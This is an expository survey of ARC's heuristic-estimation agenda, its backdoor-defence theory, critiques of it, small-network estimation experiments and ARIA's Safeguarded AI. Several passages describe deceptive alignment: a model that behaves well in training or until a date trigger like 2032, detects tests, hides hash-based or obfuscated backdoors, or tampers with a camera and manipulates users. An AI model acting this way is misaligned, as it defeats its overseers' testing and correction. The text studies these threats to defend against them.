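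"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" lists six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, it should respect proofs, and it should ignore irrelevant arguments. No estimator was known to have all six. The simplest candidate treats every step of a computation as independent. One example in the paper is a small circuit with three input bits, whose last gate outputs 1 when the outputs of two AND gates differ. Assuming independence gives a 30/64 chance that the circuit outputs 1. The true chance is 16/64, because the AND gates share an input and their outputs tend to match. An estimator that tracks such correlations does better, but the best version in the paper sometimes returns probabilities below zero or above one.

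Valid arguments could mislead even an ideal estimator. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, with no reason to expect one over the other, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from the true value. Somebody who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed, so it matters a lot who or what chooses them.

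ARC later added a requirement about errors. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, argue that an estimator should be unable to predict its own mistakes. Their formal version, iterated estimation, requires that whenever Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In words, an estimator given only a few arguments should have a current estimate equal to its prediction of what it would estimate given more. If it predicts that more arguments would raise its estimate, the current estimate is too low. The name comes from the law of iterated expectations, the corresponding rule for averages in probability theory.

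A worked example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no further information, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. Proving that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proving that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate is 78, the exact sum. It fell by 12, but at the start there was no reason to expect a fall rather than a rise.

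A related but more elaborate requirement, error orthogonality, says that the estimator's error about Y should not be predictable from its estimate of any other quantity X:

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0, where Π₁ and Π₂ are subsets of Π.

The first bracket is the error in the estimate of Y. If that error tended to be large whenever the estimate of X was large, the estimator should have used its estimate of X to correct its estimate of Y.

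Both conditions are of limited help in finding an estimator. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by treating questions about its own output as a special case and returning the required answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried requiring errors to average out to zero over a known collection of problems. They then proved that computing such an estimator with a simple linear form is #P-hard for one natural problem, estimating the expected product of several correlated normal variables. This makes it at least as hard as a family of counting problems that computer scientists believe no efficient program can solve. Christiano and colleagues could get approximate versions under extra assumptions.

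### Surprise accounting and the no-coincidence principle

Some explanations are worthless even though they are valid. Anyone can prove that a circuit always outputs 1 by trying every input, and will learn nothing about why. Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggested scoring an explanation π of a fact φ by

log G(φ | π) − |π|

where |π| is the length of the explanation. The first term measures how surprising the fact still looks once one has the explanation. The second charges for the explanation itself, since each of its steps may be a coincidence too. This became known at ARC as surprise accounting.

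A circuit with ten input bits has 1,024 possible inputs. If it outputs 1 on all of them, and each output is treated as a coin flip, that result has probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1,024 bits of surprise. An exhaustive check removes this surprise, but each of its 1,024 steps happened to come out right, so the total, which includes the surprise in the argument itself, does not fall. Pointing out that the last gate computes "z or not z" removes the surprise and adds only a few bits. Christiano, Neyman and Xu concede that an argument's length is too crude a measure of the surprise it adds, because many steps in an argument are not surprising at all.

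This way of scoring is useful only if good explanations exist. ARC's bet that they do is the no-coincidence principle: whenever something happens in mathematics that looks wildly improbable, there is a reason for it. The 2022 paper contains an early formal version. One side first presents arguments that make a statement φ look as unlikely as possible, and the other side then presents whatever arguments it has in φ's favour. Write G*(φ) for the estimate at the end. The condition is that for some small constant ε,

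G*(φ) > ε × 2^(−|φ|) for every true statement φ,

where |φ| is the length of the statement in bits. Some improbable statements do come true by luck. One of the 2ᵏ possible claims about the first k digits of a random binary number has to be right, and no argument will single it out in advance. But there are only so many short statements, so a short one should not be true against much longer odds than its length allows. If it is, somebody has overlooked an argument.

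The evidence for this comes from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1, and mathematicians eventually found a heuristic reason. The presumption of independence predicts about three solutions of a³ + b³ = c³ with numbers up to a million, but there are none, because an identity ties large solutions to small ones. Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn readers not to take the figure too seriously, since without a formal standard for such arguments they could be too easily convinced.

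The Alignment Research Center later took up a question from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had asked why mathematicians sometimes believe that unproved statements are likely to be true. ARC's answer included a version of the principle that computer scientists could try to prove or refute. Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of that form, and each has roughly a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an output of that form, so a typical circuit should have about 2ⁿ exceptions. With n = 10, that is about a thousand exceptions, and the chance of none at all is around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that there is an efficient (polynomial-time) checking program V such that:

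1. for every circuit C with property P, there is a piece of advice π, of length at most polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

In words, every circuit with this unusual property has a reasonably short reason for it that a computer can check, and ordinary circuits have no such reason. V may be wrong about a few circuits. If it could never be wrong, the advice would amount to a proof, and most complexity theorists doubt that short proofs always exist for properties like this one. Eric Neyman had described a similar idea in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), for circuits that always output 1. In his version, most circuits that sometimes output 0 should have no such argument in their favour.

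A trained network that behaves well on every test is also very unusual, since nearly all settings of its weights would produce nonsense. If the principle holds, there is a reason for its good behaviour, which might be that it protects the diamond or that it detects that it is being tested.

### Backdoors and obfuscation

A model may behave as it does for a reason that is impossible to find. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on particular inputs, called triggers, and leaves it otherwise normal. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to the model's weights, if the defender has to judge the model without seeing the trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied an easier task, set up as a four-step game,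 in which the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it appears.

1. The attacker picks a function f from some class F, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

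With unlimited computing time, whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. The defender can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). To do so, the defender learns a new function from examples, checks whether it agrees with the suspect one on the given input, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. A function with a backdoor that affects so few inputs must be unusual for its class, and a newly learned function will not reproduce the backdoor.

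When computing time is realistically limited, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. The reverse does not hold, at least in a standard idealised model of computation, where some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. But the class of all circuits of reasonable (polynomial) size has no efficient defence, given two assumptions that cryptographers widely accept. The attacker uses an obfuscator, a program that rewrites circuits so that no efficient observer can distinguish two that behave identically. By obfuscating the circuit before and after changing its output on the trigger, the attacker can limit any efficient defender to barely better than a coin flip.

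Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI cooperates when it sees signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, and could more plausibly produce a network that is just very hard to decipher. They also point out that the analogy makes defence look too easy in one respect, because real training does not pick the trigger at random. A defence that works by learning a new function also offers little reassurance if learning is what produced the deception.

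They are more hopeful about defences that inspect how a function computes its answer. They found one for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. When all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them has to sit at the end of a long series of questions. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and flag it if it takes too many questions to classify. Nobody has a comparable defence for neural networks.

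The impossibility result is compatible with the no-coincidence principle, under which a short reason exists but may be hard to find. In the circuit attack, the reason is the attacker's secret key, and a defender who had it would spot the trigger easily. Because such a reason can be hard to find in a finished network, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to watch the whole training run and record each piece of structure as the network acquires it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, says that standard analysis of a finished network would be hopeless in the worst case if its weights were obfuscated.

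### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. He explained why in a series of posts in 2025, which ARC announced on its site. ARC researchers replied in the discussion, and in 2026 a researcher who had recently returned to ARC answered the objections again, more boldly.

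Matolcsi doubts that anyone will find a formal language for heuristic arguments, because mathematicians have used such arguments for centuries without one and creating it would revolutionize the subject. He is also unsure about the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture says that certain square grids of +1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC could find no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore committed to the view that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason it is true. One ARC researcher replied that the best case for the work rests on the more modest goal of a framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He expected such a framework to be useful for something, much as a complete reverse-engineering of a network would be.

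Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, and nothing in the weights explains that history. Any explanation of the model therefore has to include such facts as assumptions. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked to" can also be assumed as a brute fact about the data, the explanation will never uncover deception, and Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts can be assumed. One researcher first replied that ARC might postpone the problem by studying networks in purely mathematical settings, but after discussing it with colleagues conceded that Matolcsi was basically right, since any model dangerous enough to matter will have learned from real data.

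The 2026 answer takes only facts about the source of the data as given and requires an explanation for everything that follows from computation. How much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen follows from computation, so ARC now expects to derive this, though it would once have accepted it as a brute fact. ARC would also prefer the facts about the data to be simple, such as "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts would not treat it as given.

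A related objection is that a search for the best explanation might run out of time before it reached anything to do with deception. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both, and the search might use up its time working out the law of gravity. One early reply compared the search to ordinary training, in which a model learns what to memorise and what to derive without explicit instruction. The rejoinder was that training only has to make the model perform well, whereas the search has to uncover scheming that contributes nothing to performance. In 2026 ARC answered that it no longer needs to ration effort in this way. It wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that captures all the structure the network has learned. An estimator that gets more accurate with more computing time would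 then handle the unstructured details.

While Matolcsi was at ARC, researchers there often tried to narrow the search by assuming they had a trustworthy but slow detector of catastrophes, so that they would only have to explain why the detector almost never goes off. Matolcsi objected that they had no way to work back from the detector to the relevant parts of the model. An ARC researcher agreed that the purely mathematical version of this idea was not very compelling. Explaining even formally defined events might require facts about the real data the model learned from, and a method limited to formally defined inputs and catastrophes would be less useful.

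An AI also relies on things outside itself, such as a Python interpreter, the internet and people. ARC had said that an explanation needs no more knowledge than the model has, but it also wants to explain what really happens rather than what the model predicts. Matolcsi could not see how an explanation could meet both conditions. An ARC researcher later replied that a separate component would learn the necessary facts about the environment, much as the model does. The researcher also said that ARC had spent less time on this problem than on the others.

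Explanations that appeal to purposes raise a further difficulty. People expect to find food in a shop because competent employees are trying to stock it, though few could say how the food got there. An explanation of an AI's success may need similar steps. But "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" works equally well as an explanation whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the camera. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job. ARC agrees that it arises when an AI builds another AI. It aims to align systems of the present kind and does not promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning its successors.

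Finally, ARC has to build its explanation alongside the model from the start of training, when the model is only learning to predict text. If a company preferred to keep refining a model it had already trained, ARC might have to ask it to start again. The first ARC researcher to reply agreed with this objection and with the general complaint that the plan is hugely ambitious, and added little except that ARC's priority was to find points of disagreement it could test.

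Matolcsi reported that his colleagues usually gave the full plan a 10–20% chance of success. He put the chance at roughly zero, though he thought the attempt might well produce a useful technique. When the 2026 replies appeared, he said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

Those replies answer his question about where to draw the line, but they require a complete account of the structure in a network. The researcher who wrote them acknowledged that this makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious and puts the difficulty in its earlier steps. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that ARC does not yet have one non-trivial example of those steps in which it fully understands how to describe a network's structure and pass the description to an estimator. It adds that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

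Mechanistic anomaly detection has made even less progress. According to the same Alignment Research Center (ARC) account, by mid-2026 nobody had turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence that it would work. The author could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, though many colleagues were optimistic. ARC's standard is a game between a builder and a breaker, and there is not yet a proposal for the breaker to attack. ARC now lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan and has put most of its effort into estimating how networks behave, which is much easier to state as a mathematical problem.

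## Estimating behaviour better than sampling: ARC's testable version of its goal

Developers usually estimate how often a model misbehaves by running it many times and counting the failures. This works poorly when failures are rare. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a million trials, that limit is three in a million, which would still allow about 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

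The limit also assumes that real use resembles the trials. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) says the main reason to care about tiny probabilities is that an event that almost never happens in testing can become common when circumstances change. He imagines a model that keeps checking whether it is 2032 yet, behaves well while the answer is no, and does something completely different once the answer is yes. Testers could show it newspaper articles with altered dates, but an intelligent model might detect the inconsistencies and infer that it was being tested. The trigger could even be an input that a hash function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, turns into a long string of zeros. Testers might then have no practical way to find such an input.

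Looking inside the model may make the task easier. Suppose that three neurons each check for one clue about the date, such as the president's name, and that the model misbehaves only when all three fire. If each neuron fires on one input in a million, independently of the others, all three fire on one input in 10¹⁸. A tester who only watches for misbehaviour therefore needs about 10¹⁸ trials to see it once. A tester who watches the neurons needs a few million trials to estimate how often each one fires, and can then multiply the three rates without ever seeing all three fire together. The multiplication relies on the presumption of independence, though, and real clues about the date would probably tend to occur together.

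The tester still needs a range of inputs in which the trigger is possible. Hilton suggests randomising the details that are hard to fake. Nobody knows who will be president in 2032, but if testers try many names and many versions of other details, a few combinations may trigger the model. A good estimator would detect the danger without anyone having to identify those combinations.

### Experiments on small language models

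Hilton and Gabe Wu, then a visitor at ARC, tried this on language models with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens (words or pieces of words). They used a harmless event in place of a catastrophe, which was the model ranking one particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happened on fewer than one input in 100,000 but more than about one in a billion. They measured the true rates by running the models on a billion inputs, then gave each estimation method only enough computing power to run about 100,000.

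On that budget, plain sampling is little better than guessing a constant. The best method that used the model's internals splits the final internal state on each input into two parts, then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other. This turns 100,000 runs into as many as ten billion artificial cases, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. It clearly beat plain sampling but lost to two versions of importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for that bias.

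Black-box methods, which work from inputs and outputs, were therefore ahead. Hilton points out that the distinction is blurry, since his importance sampling also used gradients from inside the model. He still expected white-box methods, which use the internals, to do better eventually, because importance sampling has no obvious way to find a trigger like the hash. ARC went back to simpler networks, where it could prove which methods work.

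### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) organises its current work around a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. An ARC researcher states it in an average-case form: for any architecture and any required precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over randomly chosen systems with that architecture. A mechanistic estimator works from a model's weights and structure, without assuming that unseen outputs resemble sampled ones.

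Suppose that a network's output has a variance of 1 over random inputs. Sampling then needs about 1/ε² runs to get its average output right to within a typical error of ε. Ignoring constant factors, the principle requires an estimator G that takes no longer than those runs and satisfies

E_θ[ (G(θ, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ] ≤ ε²

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a random input, M_θ(x) for the output, and E for an average over the variable in its subscript. G has to estimate the inner average for a given network. The outer average measures G's error over many networks with random weights, so G can be badly wrong about a few of them.

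The intuition is that sampling checks a system at random, and choosing what to check should work at least as well. ARC also makes the much broader conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is given a record of how training or some other process selected the weights. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths of each program's strategy, without having them play.

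For a time ARC hoped that mechanistic estimators could beat sampling, not just match it. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the fraction of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. It also reports a counterexample to the general conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved during a collaboration between the two organisations. The counterexample does not refute ARC's original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimators match sampling.

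### What counts as mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle in full generality. Hilton says that people at ARC can confidently classify most particular methods. Their test is whether a method ever generalises from one case to another without identifying a reason why it should. The Alignment Research Center gives several examples of what the test forbids:

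- inferring that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs;
- inferring that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 samples, even if a mechanistic calculation produced the distribution those samples came from;
- building some very complicated object out of the model and trusting its average over 100 samples.

The last two rules exist because a deceptive model might also fool a test of its components. These rules also exclude ARC's own early method for language models, which starts from sampled internal states, and the three-neuron shortcut, which samples how often each neuron fires.

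An example from number theory shows that the calculations for sampling and mechanistic estimation can differ only in the final divisor. Let λ(i) be +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average of λ over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, and picks 1,000 of them at random. If 530 have an even number of prime factors and 470 an odd number, the values of λ add up to 60. A sampler divides by 1,000 and estimates the average as 0.06. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Under that presumption, the expected sum of the remaining values is still zero after seeing the sample, so the estimator divides 60 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000006. The true average is very close to zero, so the second estimate is much better.

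The mechanistic estimator can also choose its numbers at random, but it may not assume that the unchecked numbers are similar to the checked ones. It could fail badly if its presumptions were wrong. Mathematicians have proved that λ averages out to zero in the long run, but not that its values are independent. Following the no-coincidence principle, ARC claims that if the values were not independent, there would be an argument showing this, which someone could supply to the estimator.

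### Cumulant propagation

ARC's best example of a mechanistic estimator works on multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer receives a list of n numbers, multiplies it by an n × n grid of weights, and applies an activation function to every result. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's width is n, and its depth is the number of hidden layers. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate such a network's average output on random inputs without running it on any of them.

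Cumulant propagation tracks the cumulants of the numbers at each layer, a series of statistics, up to some order K. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which show how much the numbers vary and how far they vary together. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and are zero for an exact Gaussian.

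1. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs, which are independent Gaussian numbers with average 0 and variance 1. All other cumulants are zero.
2. At each grid of weights W, it updates the cumulants by ordinary algebra. A list of averages μ becomes Wμ, and a table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Third-order cumulants need three copies of W, and so on.
3. At each activation function, it approximates. It rewrites the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family suited to Gaussian variables, and keeps the first few terms.
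4. It repeats the last two steps for every layer and returns the averages it has at the end.

The way Wu and colleagues draw the weights gives a typical neuron in the first hidden layer an input with variance 2. For a Gaussian with average 0 and standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU is σ/√(2π), which here is about 0.56. In later layers, a neuron's input is no longer exactly Gaussian, but in a wide network it is approximately Gaussian because it is the sum of many weakly related numbers.

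The approximation in the third step works for a similar reason. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the Gaussian inputs to two neurons, φ is the activation function, and the a's are coefficients from its Hermite expansion, then

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) × aₖ(i) × aₖ(j) × Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

In a network of width n, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n. At width 256, that is 1/16 and its square is 1/256, so the later terms soon become negligible. A neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm must treat those terms separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate treatment and a related correction, wider networks no longer gave smaller errors.

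### How well it works

Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of width n and any fixed depth, the fastest version of their method needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach a small enough error ε, while sampling needs n²/ε². The advantage is therefore a factor of n. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions. The experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but still followed the predicted pattern.

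Wu and colleagues tested the method on five sets of random weights, and ran about 17 billion samples through each network to find the right answers. At width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, they became less efficient than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling with evenly spread inputs was at most ten times as efficient as plain sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code does less well when measured by running time.

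The results on rare events matter more for safety. In networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues estimated the chance that a value in the last hidden layer exceeded a high threshold. With the same amount of computing, sampling could do 5,695 runs, which makes it worse than answering "zero" for events rarer than one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, about one in 570,000, and still beat the other methods they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

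All these networks were untrained, with random weights. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates have no guarantee once training changes the weights. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the estimate has to be extremely precise.

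Trained networks are much harder, even when they are tiny. ARC trained a collection of them, called AlgZoo, on simple algorithmic tasks. One has 432 parameters and is trained to identify the second largest of ten numbers. Sampling shows that its accuracy is about 95.3%. ARC only partly understands how the network does this, and cannot yet derive the accuracy mechanistically to the standard it wants. The random networks with four hidden layers, which cumulant propagation handles well, have about 328,000 weights. The difficulty comes from the structure that training puts into a network, and ARC would regard an explanation of the AlgZoo models as a huge milestone.

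### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to improve on its results for random networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC admitted that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and said it was very confident that people could improve them. Contestants could use any technique, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, scores each program on its error within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations.

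The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, and the leading entries appeared to combine ARC's third-order method with learned corrections. For Phase 1, which offered $50,000 in prizes, the organisers raised the depth to 32. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best-performing methods in that phase tended to be variations on sampling.

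*A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant's survey of the published entries, suggests why. ARC's third-order method was 46 times as good as sampling at depth 4 but only 1.3 times as good at depth 32, where it was also unstable. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated averages, and later layers carry it forward without reducing it. Neurons with inputs close to zero also tend to switch on and off together, and a calculation that treats neurons one at a time cannot represent this.

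Several teams used the mechanistic calculation to support sampling. One used a low-compute version to sort neurons into nearly always off, nearly always on, and uncertain, and then used its samples on the uncertain ones. Others ran the calculation alongside a sampler to cancel part of the sampler's random error. The survey has two weaknesses. Its author wrote it with help from a language model, and the teams at the top of the public leaderboard had published nothing, so their methods are unknown.

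For Phase 2, which offered another $100,000 in prizes, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, and said this was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The change makes sense for research because ARC's theory concerns wide networks, but a win for a mechanistic method would now be less impressive. ARC cares less about the scores than about the ideas. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it reserves separate prizes for the method that teaches it most, and expresses less interest in heavy sampling and finely tuned constants. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on fresh networks. Phase 2 entries closed on 17 October 2026, and a contestant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners.

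Phase 1 is evidence against ARC's current algorithms. It is weaker evidence against the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough estimator exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

### The five ingredients of ARC's plan

Better estimators are one part of a longer plan by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC hopes to record structure while a model trains and give it to an estimator as "advice". The estimator would then calculate the chance that the model causes a catastrophe, and training would push that number down, even if nobody had ever seen the model misbehave. ARC lists five requirements for this plan.

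| Ingredient | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Exist for some random systems, including wide and fairly shallow networks |
| Tools that find structure during training and turn it into advice | Half-formed |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Hardly begun, though ARC now sees specific technical questions to work on |
| Something to align the model to | Hardly begun |
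| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | An idea without a mathematical statement |

Real-world inputs are difficult because no formula describes what people will ask a chatbot. ARC has to learn from samples how often they want homework help or relationship advice. ARC considers this acceptable because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimized to look good to overseers, though data tampered with by an attacker would be an exception. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution whose average is unknown. The estimator uses the samples to estimate the average, then calculates the model's behaviour mechanistically over the whole distribution. This gives a smaller error than running the model on the same samples. ARC has spent very little time on harder cases.

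The fourth ingredient is a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs, or the states of the world they lead to. It doesn't have to be practical to compute, but without it "catastrophe" is undefined and the estimator has nothing to estimate. No short list of rules captures morality, so the candidates all involve deferring to someone. The model could defer to its users' later judgements, or to its own guess about what some idealised version of them would want. The ARC researcher favours a modest version of the second idea, in which an AI keeps its user safe and helps them learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leaves the hard questions to their future self.

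This creates a technical problem much like the one in the vault. An AI can get the user's future self to judge it well by making the world better or by influencing the user, and the scoring function must reward only making the world better. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and does not expect ARC to be able to test any solution for years. Soares and Fallenstein treated specifying beneficial goals as one of three main problems, and ARC has mostly postponed it.

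### Average-case estimates and the worst-case standard

When ARC began work on eliciting latent knowledge, it rejected any method for which it could find one plausible story of failure. The average-case principle is much weaker, because an estimator can satisfy it and still be completely wrong about some networks, as long as they are rare among random ones. Those rare networks include every usefully trained network and any random network in which somebody has planted a backdoor. Even complete success on random networks would therefore not meet ARC's original criterion.

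Matching sampling is also a weak standard for rare catastrophes. If an event has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, an estimator that always outputs zero has a smaller average error than sampling with a million trials. To be useful for safety, an estimator has to do much better than sampling on such events, as cumulant propagation did at high thresholds, and it has to do so on trained networks.

Advice is supposed to close the gap between random and trained networks. A trained network looks very unusual among all possible settings of its weights, but it may be typical of the networks that its training process produces. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe it completely, but using that short description would mean repeating the whole training run. The advice might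 therefore be a series of programs, each longer and quicker to run than the last. With such advice, the estimator could treat AlphaZero as a typical product of its training, which would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one.

Similarly, an estimator given no information about a backdoor will miss it, but one given its location can calculate how often it will be triggered. ARC also wants the advice to include every fact the model learns. In the vault example, the breaker could win by letting the AI exploit something about transistors that no human knew. If the estimator received that fact when the model learned it, the plan to exploit it would raise the estimated probability of catastrophe.

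ARC's broader conjecture, in which the estimator receives a record of training, also covers trained and hostile networks, so ARC's final aim is about as demanding as before. The claim it can test today is much weaker, and it has no worked example of advice that turns the weaker claim into the stronger one. The weaker claim does give ARC a problem on which it can measure its progress and others can see its methods fail, as they did at depth 32. The note by Hilton and colleagues does include one worst-case result, an estimator for the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations. Such a chain has no activation functions, which make a neural network hard to analyse.

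## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: bounds on harm computed from a formal world model

ARC wants to calculate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, but it has no mathematical definition of a catastrophe and has hardly begun to describe the real-world situations that a model will face. Researchers who work on Guaranteed Safe AI start with those two tasks. They want people to describe mathematically how an AI system's surroundings behave and which outcomes are unacceptable, and then to prove that the system is unlikely to cause those outcomes. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this idea.

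### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what several existing research agendas have in common. The 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The agendas they describe all combine three components:

- A world model is an explicit mathematical description of the environment in which an AI system acts. For each state of the world and each action, it gives the probabilities of what happens next. Where nobody knows the right probabilities, it can give a whole set of possible ones.
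- A specification is a formal statement of which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the AI system against the specification, assuming that the world model is correct, and returns a quantitative guarantee.

The system's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and m is the world model. The specification ψ assigns the pair a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that π causes harm in m. The verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose that range by collective deliberation.

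This definition requires less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. A verifier may prove that harm is impossible in the world model, prove an upper limit on its probability, or return an estimate that is certain to be right only in the limit of unlimited computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. They say that strong guarantees need at least level 8, at which the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left unchecked.

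The definition also sets no conditions on how developers make the AI system or how it works inside. ARC wants to derive a network's behaviour from its structure, but here a network that nobody understands can pass if the verifier can bound what it does. The definition requires confidence before deployment, but developers may train the system first, so that confidence need not be a priori. The guarantee covers every case that the world model allows, and no others.

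### A bound for an electricity grid

Suppose that an AI controller decides every half hour how much electricity each power station and battery should supply. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification that could apply to it. Slightly simplified, it reads

P[ for some person v: Harmed(v, AI, ω) and not Harmed(v, nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω stands for everything the controller cannot choose, such as the weather, demand and equipment failures. For each ω, the world model computes what happens if the AI runs the grid and what happens if it does nothing. The probability is the share of cases, weighted by how likely they are, in which the AI harms at least one person who would otherwise have been unharmed.

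If "harmed" means losing power and each ω describes one day, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of cutting off someone who would otherwise have kept their supply. Over a year, the chance of at least one such day is then at most 3.65%. Dalrymple also wants the limit to hold separately for every plausible starting condition, so a controller that often fails on cold evenings when a power station is under repair would not pass, even if it does well on mild evenings.

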